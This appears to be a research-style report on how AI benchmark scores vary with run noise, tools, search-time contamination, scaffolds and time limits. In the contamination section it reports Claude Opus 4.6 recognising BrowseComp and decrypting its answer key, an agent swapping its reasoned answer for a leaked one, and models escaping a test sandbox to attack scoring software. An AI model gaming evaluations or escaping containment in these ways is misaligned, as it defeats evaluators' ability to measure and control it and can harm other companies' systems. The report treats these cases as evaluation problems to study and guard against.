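| The paper's other benchmarks | 0.5 points | 1.4 points | 0.5 points |

More runs reduce only the noise from sampling the model's answers. The score also depends on which questions were selected from all those an evaluator could have asked. For a model that scores 75% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, this adds a standard error of about 3 points. Part of this error cancels in a comparison between two models that answer the same questions.

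Setting the temperature to 0 does not stop an agent's scores from varying between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers 60,000 attempts at tasks, with ten full runs for each combination of model, temperature and scaffold. Scores always varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the higher temperature. With one model and scaffold, the variation was 0.7% at the higher temperature and 1.2% at temperature 0. Small rounding differences on a server can change which token is most likely, and in a long task one different token can alter every later step.

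Running each model only once can therefore put the wrong one ahead. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran each configuration 30 times, and the best model beat its closest rival in only 88% of head-to-head runs.

Some published differences are small enough to be noise. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's single-attempt score differed by up to 1.2 points between API providers. That is six tasks out of 500, so it may not reflect a real difference between the providers. Verdent also reports 82% for its own agent and 78% for Claude Code on a random subset of 100 tasks, a lead of only four tasks. Safety tests are also noisy. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run at temperature 1 matched the five-run verdict on refusals 90.3% of the time.

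Developers can reduce the noise by averaging repeated trials. Anthropic's scores for Claude Mythos Preview on several coding benchmarks are averages over five trials with default sampling, according to a notes page titled *SWE-bench*. The scores in the GPT-6 Astra announcement are "the maximum at any effort", so OpenAI tested several effort levels and reported the best result.

Choosing the best result biases the score upward, the same kind of selection bias as on Chatbot Arena. If five effort levels were equally good and each measured score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five scores would be about 2.3 points too high on average. The error is much smaller when scores still rise steeply with effort, because the highest effort level will then nearly always score best.

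## What do web search and code execution add to a score?

Tools give a model information that it wouldn't get from repeated attempts with the same knowledge. Web search lets it look up facts, and code execution lets it do exact arithmetic or test every possible case. The score then depends on what the model and its tools can find and compute together.

### The same models with and without tools

Several developers report scores with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created this benchmark because models were scoring above 90% on older tests, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

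| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

The Grok 4 scores come from *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The DeepSeek scores come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which quotes DeepSeek's model card, and the Mythos Preview scores come from a notes page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The other three rows come from Tabbit, which reproduces Anthropic's launch table. The with-tools scores in those three rows match those in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

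Tools reduce the differences between models. DeepSeek's model is 18.2 points behind Fable 5.1 without tools but 5 points behind with them, probably because tools let DeepSeek's model look up facts that Fable 5.1 already knows. But DeepSeek doesn't specify which tools it used, so its model may also have found some of the benchmark's answers online. Anthropic takes steps to prevent this.

A table that mixes scores with and without tools can reverse a ranking. Opus 5 leads DeepSeek by 13.9 points when neither model has tools and by 3.6 when both do, but DeepSeek's score with tools (60.0%) is higher than Opus 5's score without them (56.6%). OpenAI gives only a with-tools score for GPT-6 Astra, 57.2%, which is 6.4 points below Opus 5's score with tools but slightly above Opus 5's score without them.

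Readers can also attribute a whole gain to tools when part of it comes from another setting. Grok 4 Heavy scores 19 points higher than Grok 4 does without tools, but about 6 of those points come from running several agents on each question.

The with-tools scores for Mythos Preview combine web search and code execution, so they don't show how much each contributed. Mathematics tests show the effect of code execution alone more clearly. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 92.7% on AIME 2025 without tools and 99.5% with a Python tool. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and many problems ask for a count, so a short program can sometimes find the answer by checking all the cases. The higher score is a fair guide to how well o4-mini solves such problems with a computer, but weaker evidence that it can find a mathematical argument.

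### Finding the test online

*Search-time contamination* happens when a model searching during a test finds material from that test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three of Perplexity's search agents on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions). They flagged a question if any web address the agent retrieved for it led to a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets.

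The researchers flagged about 3.4% of HLE questions for each agent, about 1% of SimpleQA questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% of GPQA attempts. In one transcript, an agent worked out a wrong answer to an HLE question, then found the official answer on Hugging Face and gave that instead.

On HLE, the most expensive agent, Sonar Deep Research, was over 20 points more accurate on flagged questions than on the rest. But the flagged questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If this means 15 percentage points, the copies on Hugging Face added only about half a point to an overall HLE score, since they affected 3.4% of the questions.

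The true effect may be larger, because the check covered only one website. When the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell. Later copies and discussions of the questions may have raised the unrestricted scores, although the date filter could also have removed useful pages unrelated to the benchmark.

Turning search off had a much larger effect. Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on HLE with search as without it, so copies on Hugging Face explain little of the gain. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

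Wang and colleagues covered more websites. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks and had a language model judge whether the pages it retrieved revealed the answer. Leakage was worst on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. The agent found pages that revealed the answers to 24% of the questions, and it got about 95% of those questions right.

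Search raised the agent's MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%, and a rough estimate from the published figures suggests that most of this gain did not come from leaked answers. With search on, the agent got about 85% of the questions without leaked answers right. Leakage added about 2.5 points if the agent would have done equally well on the leaked questions without finding their answers, and about 5.4 points if it would have got only 72.5% of them right, its score without search.

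Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4% on the biology and chemistry questions of HLE, which seems too high. That figure is apparently the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those where no benchmark-related site appeared in its search results (20.8%). But the agent found the actual answer to only three questions, which can't have added more than 2 points unless the detection method missed some cases.

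A model can also find many answers online without its score rising much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search, but it also scored 97% without it.

Even a simple search can reveal answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports searches for the first 150 characters of 513 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3% of the questions. Short answers can appear by chance, and only 13.8% of the questions met a stricter test that required the results to contain much of the question's wording as well.

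Whether finding such a page is contamination depends on what the score is meant to show. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts earlier access to an answer as contamination only if it lets a system reach the score without using the claimed ability. Exam questions circulate on revision sites, where a product with web search can find them too. A high MedMCQA score with search is therefore a fair guide for a student who wants answers to old exam questions, but not for a doctor with a new patient.

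Angulo and colleagues also argue that evaluators must check for and report this kind of leakage in every run. A benchmark's creators can't rule it out in advance, because it depends on what a particular model could access and what it did. Keeping the questions private doesn't help once someone posts a copy online. Code execution can also expose answers without internet access, since the files in a software repair task may include a version history that contains the real fix.

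### Blocklists and models that recognise the test

For the HLE run with tools, Anthropic blocked Mythos Preview from searching or opening sites known to discuss the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 then checked every transcript for answers taken from such sources, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 includes the HLE blocklist in an appendix, so other evaluators can use it.

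A blocklist covers only the sites its creators know about. HLE and GPQA are behind access controls on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues found that other people had uploaded open copies. Some had removed the *canary string*, a distinctive text that helps developers keep a benchmark out of training data. The researchers recommend several layers of filters and checks, since each one will miss some leaks.

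BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, has a stronger protection. Its answers are encrypted so that they don't appear in ordinary search results. Claude Opus 4.6 got around this in two runs, in which it inferred that it might be taking a test, worked out which one and decrypted the answers, according to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*.

According to The Decoder, the model went through a list of known benchmarks and ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions. It then found BrowseComp's encryption method and password in public code and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool couldn't open the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers. The model needed search to find the file and code execution to read it, so allowing both tools can expose a test to leaks that neither tool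 would cause alone.

Unintended solutions had little effect on the published scores. In a test with several agents working together, Anthropic found 11 problems with such solutions, mostly because of ordinary leaks in papers and blog posts. When it removed the leaks and ran these problems again, the system still solved eight, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The more serious problem is that answers will be harder to hide from models that can search for longer and write better code.

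Agents may also leave clues for each other. A discussion on the forum Tildes quotes Anthropic's explanation that some online shops automatically create a permanent page for every search query, even if no product matches. One agent's queries could then appear in a later agent's search results.

Cutting off internet access prevents most of these leaks, but a capable model may break out. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and attacked another company's systems. OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators found that the attack targeted the scoring software.

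### The evaluator's tools and the user's

Search tools vary, so a user with web search may still get different results from an evaluator's. OpenRouter, a company that passes API requests on to many models, ran Claude Opus 5 at high effort on HLE with three search providers and three turn limits (OpenRouter, *HLE*).

| Search provider | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 75.3% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
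| Exa | 68.5% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Parallel | 60.1% | 65.0% | 68.6% |

The provider seems to matter at least as much as the number of turns. But several of these scores come from fewer than 100 questions, and the 95% interval for the best one runs from 67.4% to 85.0%, so the smaller differences may be noise. Raising the limit from one turn to 25 also increases the average cost, which with Perplexity goes from $0.16 to $0.46 a question.

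OpenRouter expects its scores to be lower than those of full agents, because the model received only excerpts from search results and could not open pages or run code. Yet Opus 5 scored above Anthropic's with-tools result of 63.6% in eight of the nine configurations. OpenRouter used text-only questions, small samples and a different grading model, which might explain this. Leakage might also explain it, since the questions are public and OpenRouter doesn't mention a blocklist.

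Token limits also differ. Anthropic let Mythos Preview use up to 3 million tokens on HLE, presumably per question, and compacted its context every 50,000 tokens. LLM Reference lists another HLE run with a limit of 1 million. Someone who asks one question in a chat app probably gets far fewer. The code sandbox, the isolated environment where a model runs its programs, can also have different software installed or a shorter time limit.

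OpenRouter offers a plugin that searches for the question once before the model begins, and a server tool that lets the model choose when to search and what for. The plugin guarantees a search even when the model would otherwise have answered incorrectly from memory, but it doesn't allow a second search if the first finds nothing useful. The plugin may also be more likely to find leaked answers, because it searches for the question itself.

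A model used through an API usually can't search unless the programmer adds a search tool. In an app with search, the model may still answer from memory if the question looks easy. HLE's questions are obviously hard, so a model may search more often in the test than it does for ordinary users. A with-tools score would then overstate how much those users gain from search.

### Are tool-free scores the artificial ones?

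Data Science Dojo, a training company, argues that Fable 5.1's with-tools score matters more for most real uses. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes the official leaderboard for excluding tools, which it says leaves people confused about the best result. Both are probably right about chat apps and coding agents, which usually come with tools, so a tool-free score may understate what these products can do.

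But many programmers use a model through an API without tools. A company that sorts customer emails or extracts dates from contracts sends the model text and gets text back. Web search would add cost and delay, and could expose confidential information. The tool-free condition is this company's production setting. If it needs a model with expert knowledge, the 13.9-point gap between Opus 5 and DeepSeek's model without tools is more relevant than the 3.6-point gap with them.

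Tool-free scores are also better for tracking progress between models. Web pages and search engines change, and copies of a benchmark accumulate online, so the same model with search might do better on the same test a year later. Tool-free scores are still imperfect, because a model may have seen public questions during training.

A with-tools score on HLE isn't a very good measure of search ability either. Han and colleagues point out that knowledge benchmarks were not designed to test how well a model searches, and they recommend benchmarks such as BrowseComp instead.

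Web search should make little difference on tasks that depend on reading an image correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and searching the web doesn't help a model count the mugs in a user's picture.

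Developers can inform customers who use tools and those who don't by publishing scores both with and without tools, as Anthropic does for HLE. OpenAI published only a with-tools score for GPT-6 Astra, from which API customers who use no tools can learn little about what to expect.

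## How much of a coding score comes from the scaffold?

Tools are only one part of a scaffold. In a coding test, the scaffold also affects which files the model reads, how it edits them, how it learns that an edit failed and when the work ends. A model usually gets similar scores with two well-made scaffolds, at least within the precision of the tests so far. A badly suited scaffold can lower the score by many points, and even when two scaffolds lead to similar scores, one can cost twice as much as the other.

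### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a calendar program rejects 29 February, and a coding agent has to fix the bug. The scaffold first combines the bug report with its own instructions. METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, uses fairly simple prompts in its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. According to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have much more elaborate prompts, which tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

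A list may keep the model from skipping a step, but it can also lead the model to stick with a bad plan. In one of METR's runs with Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the last of four planned steps before it identified its solution as poor. It then submitted that solution instead of trying another approach.

Next, the model has to find the code that checks dates. In ReAct, it takes one action at a time and uses the result to choose the next one. Claude Code can also start *subagents*, which are separate runs of the model, to search the code. A subagent keeps irrelevant files out of the main run's context, but it may also leave out a detail the main run needed.

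The model can change the code with shell commands or an editing tool, such as the fairly sophisticated one in Codex. Before each action, Triframe makes one model call to suggest a strategy, several to propose actions and others to rate the proposals. It then carries out only the highest-rated action. A single attempt in Triframe therefore includes some of the benefit of parallel attempts.

The model then runs the program's tests. If they fail, the scaffold adds the error message to the context and the model tries again. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found that agents that checked their results, for example by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. A scaffold that forced every model to check its work might help less, because agents may find it easier to check their work on easier tasks.

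The run ends when the model declares the task finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time. These limits change as models improve. In July 2026, Scale Labs raised the limit from 250 steps to 500 for newer models in *SWE Atlas*, its benchmark of questions about large codebases.

At the end of many of METR's runs with Codex, GPT-5 wrote a short report and offered to do more if the user wanted. In the product, a user could accept and the work would continue, but in the test the run ended there because nobody was there to reply.

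### What SWE-bench showed before its retirement

SWE-bench Verified was for years the best-known test of this kind of work. It has 500 tasks from Python projects, and a model's change to the code counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Some of the problems had appeared in leading models' training data. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions.

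Scores on SWE-bench Verified are therefore outdated, but comparisons between scaffolds on the same tasks are still informative. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models, some at two effort levels, on a smaller version of the benchmark. They compared SWE-Agent, a scaffold for repairing software, with a generalist scaffold that has the same setup for every benchmark. SWE-Agent scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, a specialised scaffold called CORE-Agent scored higher than the generalist one in nine of 12.

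If the scaffolds were equally good and the comparisons independent, a result at least as lopsided as 11 to 1 would occur less than 1% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 9 to 3 about 15% of the time. The evidence that specialised scaffolds score higher is therefore much stronger for software repair. The generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so it may still have been good value on some tasks despite its lower scores.

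A scaffold that helps older models can hold back newer ones. Claude Opus 4.5 performed much better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, whose detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared effort levels, and higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 cases. Their abstract states that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but some of the 21 cases were ties. For Anthropic's models, "high" meant a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens, far below the output cap that Anthropic now suggests for Claude Opus 5 at its top effort levels. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much current models gain from more effort.

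The project also found that the official scaffold for a customer service benchmark had actual test examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they excluded the results. A scaffold can raise a score by revealing answers, even if the model has no web access.

### The same model in different scaffolds

METR tested whether its general scaffolds understate what models can do in the companies' own products. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. For each combination, it measured the *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

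Neither Claude Code nor Codex gave a significantly longer time horizon than the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR resampled its results to estimate how much they might vary by chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon estimate barely changed.

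The comparison may be slightly unfair to Claude Code and Codex. In METR's preliminary tests of its own two scaffolds, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each company's scaffold with the stronger of its own two for that model. METR also says that the software it used to run Claude Code and Codex was rough, and that the GPT-5-Codex model might suit Codex much better than GPT-5 does. It doubts that this model would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a large gain.

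METR's measurements are also imprecise. In a reply to the essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a member of METR agreed that the confidence intervals are large but said they come mostly from uncertainty about the choice of tasks. That uncertainty affects a comparison of two scaffolds less than it affects a single score, because both scaffolds attempt the same tasks.

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested newer models on 80 private coding tasks. He compared each company's agent software with deepagents, a general scaffold, and again neither company's scaffold had a clear advantage. FrontierHarness, a comparison on the platform of the company Runta, includes more scaffolds, with 360 runs of the open Chinese model Kimi K3 in 12 configurations of nine scaffolds. The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine* reports that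 Databricks, a software company, also compared scaffolds on its own code.

| Model | Scaffolds | Share of tasks solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's agent software and deepagents | 48.8% and 50.0% | Arjmandi |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's Codex software and deepagents | 55.6% and 54.4% | Arjmandi |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | Claude Code and Pi | 85% and 87%, in either order | The Decoder |
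| Kimi K3 | 12 configurations | From 50.0% to 66.7% | FrontierHarness |

The spread for Kimi K3 looks much larger than the others, but each configuration had only 30 runs. The best configuration solved 20 tasks and the worst solved 15, a gap that could easily arise by chance among 12 equally good scaffolds. The best score came from Codex, which OpenAI makes for its own models. Kimi Code, the scaffold that shares the model's name, tied for seventh with 17 tasks solved. This is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the common assumption that a model does best in its own company's scaffold.

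Arjmandi's results are too imprecise to show that the scaffolds are equally good. The 95% interval for Opus 4.8 runs from a 10-point disadvantage for Anthropic's scaffold to a 7.5-point advantage, and the one for GPT-5.5 runs from −4.4 to +6.9 points. Because an interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, narrowing these to about 3 points either way would take roughly 680 tasks for Opus 4.8 and 280 for GPT-5.5.

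With Opus 4.8, the overall scores were almost equal, but Anthropic's scaffold was 9 points behind on 61 tasks from code repositories and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and he says a new experiment should confirm it. If the difference holds up, the right scaffold for Opus 4.8 depends on the type of task.

The scaffold also affects how an agent fails. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* ran two models in several scaffolds, and only the largest difference in scores was clearly more than noise. But each scaffold had its own pattern of failures, which was the same for both models. Failures in Goose mostly involved poor reasoning, while those in OpenHands came during checking or when the run reached its turn limit. In OpenCode, the agent often went through turns without acting until time ran out. A developer supervising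 the agent would notice these differences even if the scores were equal.

### Equal scores at different prices

At Databricks, Opus 4.8 cost 2.08 times as much per task in Claude Code as in Pi. In one test, Pi sent the model about a third as much context as Claude Code did. With GPT-5.5, Codex used 1,235,000 tokens and Pi used 665,000.

Arjmandi found the opposite pattern. Deepagents, a general scaffold, cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's scaffold and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's. But 58 runs on the Anthropic account have no usage record. Depending on which scaffold those runs used, the ratio for Opus 4.8 could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, so deepagents may have been cheaper for that model.

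Claude Code is the most expensive configuration in FrontierHarness, but its reported costs are hard to interpret. The paper lists a median cost of $18.34 per task and $0.29 per successful task. Claude Code solved 63% of the tasks, so the two medians could differ this much only if some of its successful runs were very cheap and others very expensive. One of the figures is probably mislabelled.

### Products on the Coding Agent Index

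The current version of Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index averages three benchmarks, according to the *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. FrontierCode has 132 tasks in which an agent changes a real code repository, and its scores depend on whether a maintainer would accept the change. Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks that an agent completes through a command line, in areas such as security and system administration. The third benchmark has 124 questions about codebases. Agents get three attempts at every task, and the index averages the results.

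Each row of the index is a combination of a scaffold, a model and its settings. The Next Web reported that GPT-6 Astra in Codex scored 67 on an earlier version of the index, about level with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, while Fable 5.1 led with 70. OpenAI's launch table for Astra gives similar figures for the first three models but leaves the entry for Fable 5.1 blank. Someone choosing between complete products can use such a ranking directly, but it doesn't isolate the scaffold's contribution because the model changes too.

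Artificial Analysis' *Claude CodeとCursor CLI*, a Japanese page comparing two scaffolds, gives Claude Code a score of 67 and Cursor CLI a score of 46. But it pairs Claude Code with Opus 5 at xhigh effort and Cursor CLI with the older GPT-5.5 at medium effort, so much or all of the 21-point gap could come from the model and the effort setting rather than the scaffold.

A better comparison keeps the model fixed. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación* charted Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Cursor CLI and OpenCode. The company has since replaced several of the underlying tests. Its methodology describes a new comparison with GPT-6 Luna and the open model GLM-5.3-Flash, both at maximum effort and mostly with each scaffold's default settings. On 23 November, the company's *Coding Agent Benchmarks* still listed the results as "Coming soon".

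Even a row that names one model may include work by another. When a model refuses a task on safety grounds, some agents switch to another, often weaker, model to finish it. Artificial Analysis scores the result like any other attempt. If the refusal ends the attempt instead, the score is zero, so the same refusal can lead to different scores under different scaffolds.

Terminal-Bench scores also need a version number. Claude Code with Opus 5 scored 85% on version 2 in Artificial Analysis' tests, while OpenAI lists Opus 5 at 52.6% on version 4.0. The newer version has harder tasks and different time and computing budgets, so the lower score doesn't mean Opus 5 got worse or OpenAI used a poor scaffold.

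### Time limits, machines and missing tasks

Some agents solve a task and still run out of time. In Arjmandi's tests, 81 runs reached the time limit, and 22 of them had already produced a correct change to the code. Those 22 are almost 3% of all the runs he graded, which is about the gap between the scores of many leading models. Artificial Analysis scores any attempt that exceeds the time limit as zero.

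A time limit also makes the score depend on the machine. If the tests for the calendar program take twice as long on a slower computer, the agent can try fewer fixes before the limit. FrontierHarness avoids this problem by giving every run the same processor allocation, memory and disk. Users' machines vary, but their agents usually don't have to stop at a benchmark's time limit.

Agents also run into technical obstacles outside their control, such as a missing file or a software package they can't load. Kapoor and colleagues found at least one such obstacle in about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. The obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure, because an agent can often work around it.

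Evaluators sometimes leave out tasks that don't work on their systems. OpenAI, for example, reports computer-use scores on a version of OSWorld 2.0 that omits the tasks needing internet access. This is reasonable if every model gets the same subset and the table names it, as OpenAI's does. The Coding Agent Index did not cover all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks until August 2026, so earlier index scores are not directly comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

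A simple calculation gives the largest effect that missing tasks could have. If a benchmark has n tasks, an evaluator omits m of them and the model scores s on the rest, its score on the full set must lie between

s(n − m)/n and (s(n − m) + m)/n

For example, a model that scores 60% after the evaluator omits five of 89 tasks would score between 56.6% and 62.2% on all 89. If the omitted tasks are unusually hard, that score is probably near the lower end.

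### The scaffolds that users get

Commercial scaffolds change so often that an evaluation can be out of date before it is published. Codex's command-line version averaged 12.4 releases a week over 293 days, according to *Don't Blame the LLM* (2026), on Daniel Vaughan's blog. OpenCode averaged 18 a week, and the code editor VS Code averaged 0.8. Many of these releases are probably too small to affect a score, but even a short change can matter.

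Anthropic changed Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7. The new model tended to write long answers, so the company added an instruction limiting it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the change internally for several weeks and found no decline on the evaluations it ran.

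After users complained about Claude Code's quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt one at a time to measure each line's effect. In one evaluation, an instruction about length lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The 3% figure probably overstates the average effect on coding, since Anthropic ran several evaluations and reported a drop on only one. But two models showed the same drop, so noise is a less likely explanation. The instruction may have hurt performance because the text a model writes between tool calls can serve as a record of its plan. The instruction was in Claude Code for only four days, so an evaluation a week earlier or later would have missed it.

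Some Anthropic staff used a version of Claude Code for testing new features, and the company promised that more of them would use the exact public version. An internal experiment had also made it harder to reproduce the separate bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. A developer's tests of its own product can therefore miss problems that customers have. Like the lower effort default in March, these problems did not affect the API.

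When OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode, it included a *developer message*, its name for instructions that rank above the user's. The message was similar to part of the one in OpenAI's product Codex. OpenAI used it to tell Astra to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated cleanup, reuse existing code and follow the repository's conventions, and ended it with "The goal is clean, mergeable code."

This instruction closely matches what FrontierCode measures. OpenAI says it did not optimise the message for the benchmark, and the message's similarity to Codex makes that plausible. The score should therefore be a better guide for Codex users than one from a run without the message. It may be too high for programmers who call Astra through the API without such instructions.

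The message makes comparisons with other models less certain. OpenAI mentions it only for Astra, which scored 53.3% on the benchmark's main set, compared with 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol ran without the message, some of the 5.8-point improvement could come from the message. Even with it, Astra finished slightly behind Claude Fable 5, which scored 53.5%.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session, instead of relying on repeated summaries. Users had to turn it on in a configuration file, but OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. A test of Astra in Codex on launch day could therefore understate how well the same model would perform on long tasks a month later.

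### Should evaluators use a shared scaffold or each company's own?

A shared scaffold makes models easier to compare because they all get the same prompts and tools. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, tests every model with Terminus-2, a scaffold that lets a model use the command line but gives it no specialised tools. The benchmark is a successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. If one model scores higher than another under these conditions, the difference can't be due to the developer's work on its own scaffold.

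Running every model in the same scaffold isn't necessarily fair, because the ranking partly measures how well each model fits that scaffold. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with a simple loop and GPT-5 with a more complicated one. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar pattern in web browsing, where Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's with another. Developers may also train a model on their own scaffold's tools, which puts it at a disadvantage with unfamiliar ones.

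A shared scaffold can also become outdated. Scale Labs raised its 250-step limit for newer models because that limit left too little room to explore. The old limit might have understated these models' ability, but the change makes their scores less comparable with those of older models.

Testing each model in its own company's scaffold gives buyers more relevant results, because buyers can see whether Codex with Astra beats Claude Code with Opus 5 on tasks like theirs, and what each costs. But a developer can raise its score by improving the scaffold without improving the model, and the next scaffold update may change the result. The evaluator therefore has to publish the scaffold's version as well as the model's name.

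The best design is probably to run each model in both kinds of scaffold on the same tasks, as Arjmandi did. If the two scores agree, the shared scaffold is good enough for tracking that model. If the model scores much higher in the company's scaffold, the shared one is probably understating what users can get. Running both roughly doubles the cost of an evaluation, and the wide intervals in Arjmandi's results suggest that 80 tasks are too few. For someone choosing now between scaffolds with similar scores, cost may be a better guide than a lead of two or three points.

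## Can an evaluation setting understate what users get?

An evaluation can leave out features that help a model in the products people use. ARC Prize's official scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 lacked two features that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and Codex. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with that scaffold and 99.9% with a second one that had both features.

### How the games work

An ARC-AGI-3 game is a series of puzzles, called levels, on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. On each turn, the player presses a key, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private games for a contest.

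Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by an AI model was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

The scoring method, *relative human action efficiency*, rewards a model for finishing in few moves. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the model took, then

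level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning or using tools between moves doesn't lower a model's score, however long it takes.

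Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

A score of 100% is well above a typical person's score, because the baseline leaves out people who didn't finish a level. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

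### What the official scaffold discarded

In the official scaffold, a model has no tools and gets a short prompt that includes an instruction to win the game and the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." But the reply doesn't include the model's private reasoning, which the scaffold discarded after each action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. If it had worked out that a red block moves only when a blue one touches it, but replied only with its next move, it had to work out the rule again.

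The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, the conversation can hold at most 42 grids. People need about 50 actions for one level of the public game vc33. Even a model that played as efficiently as a person could therefore lose its record of the start of that level before finishing it.

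*Retained reasoning* and compaction each address one of these two problems. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so the model can use its earlier conclusions and plans. Compaction summarises a long history, which loses some detail but can preserve a rule the model learned on the first level. Retained reasoning also makes the history longer, so a long game is more likely to need compaction.

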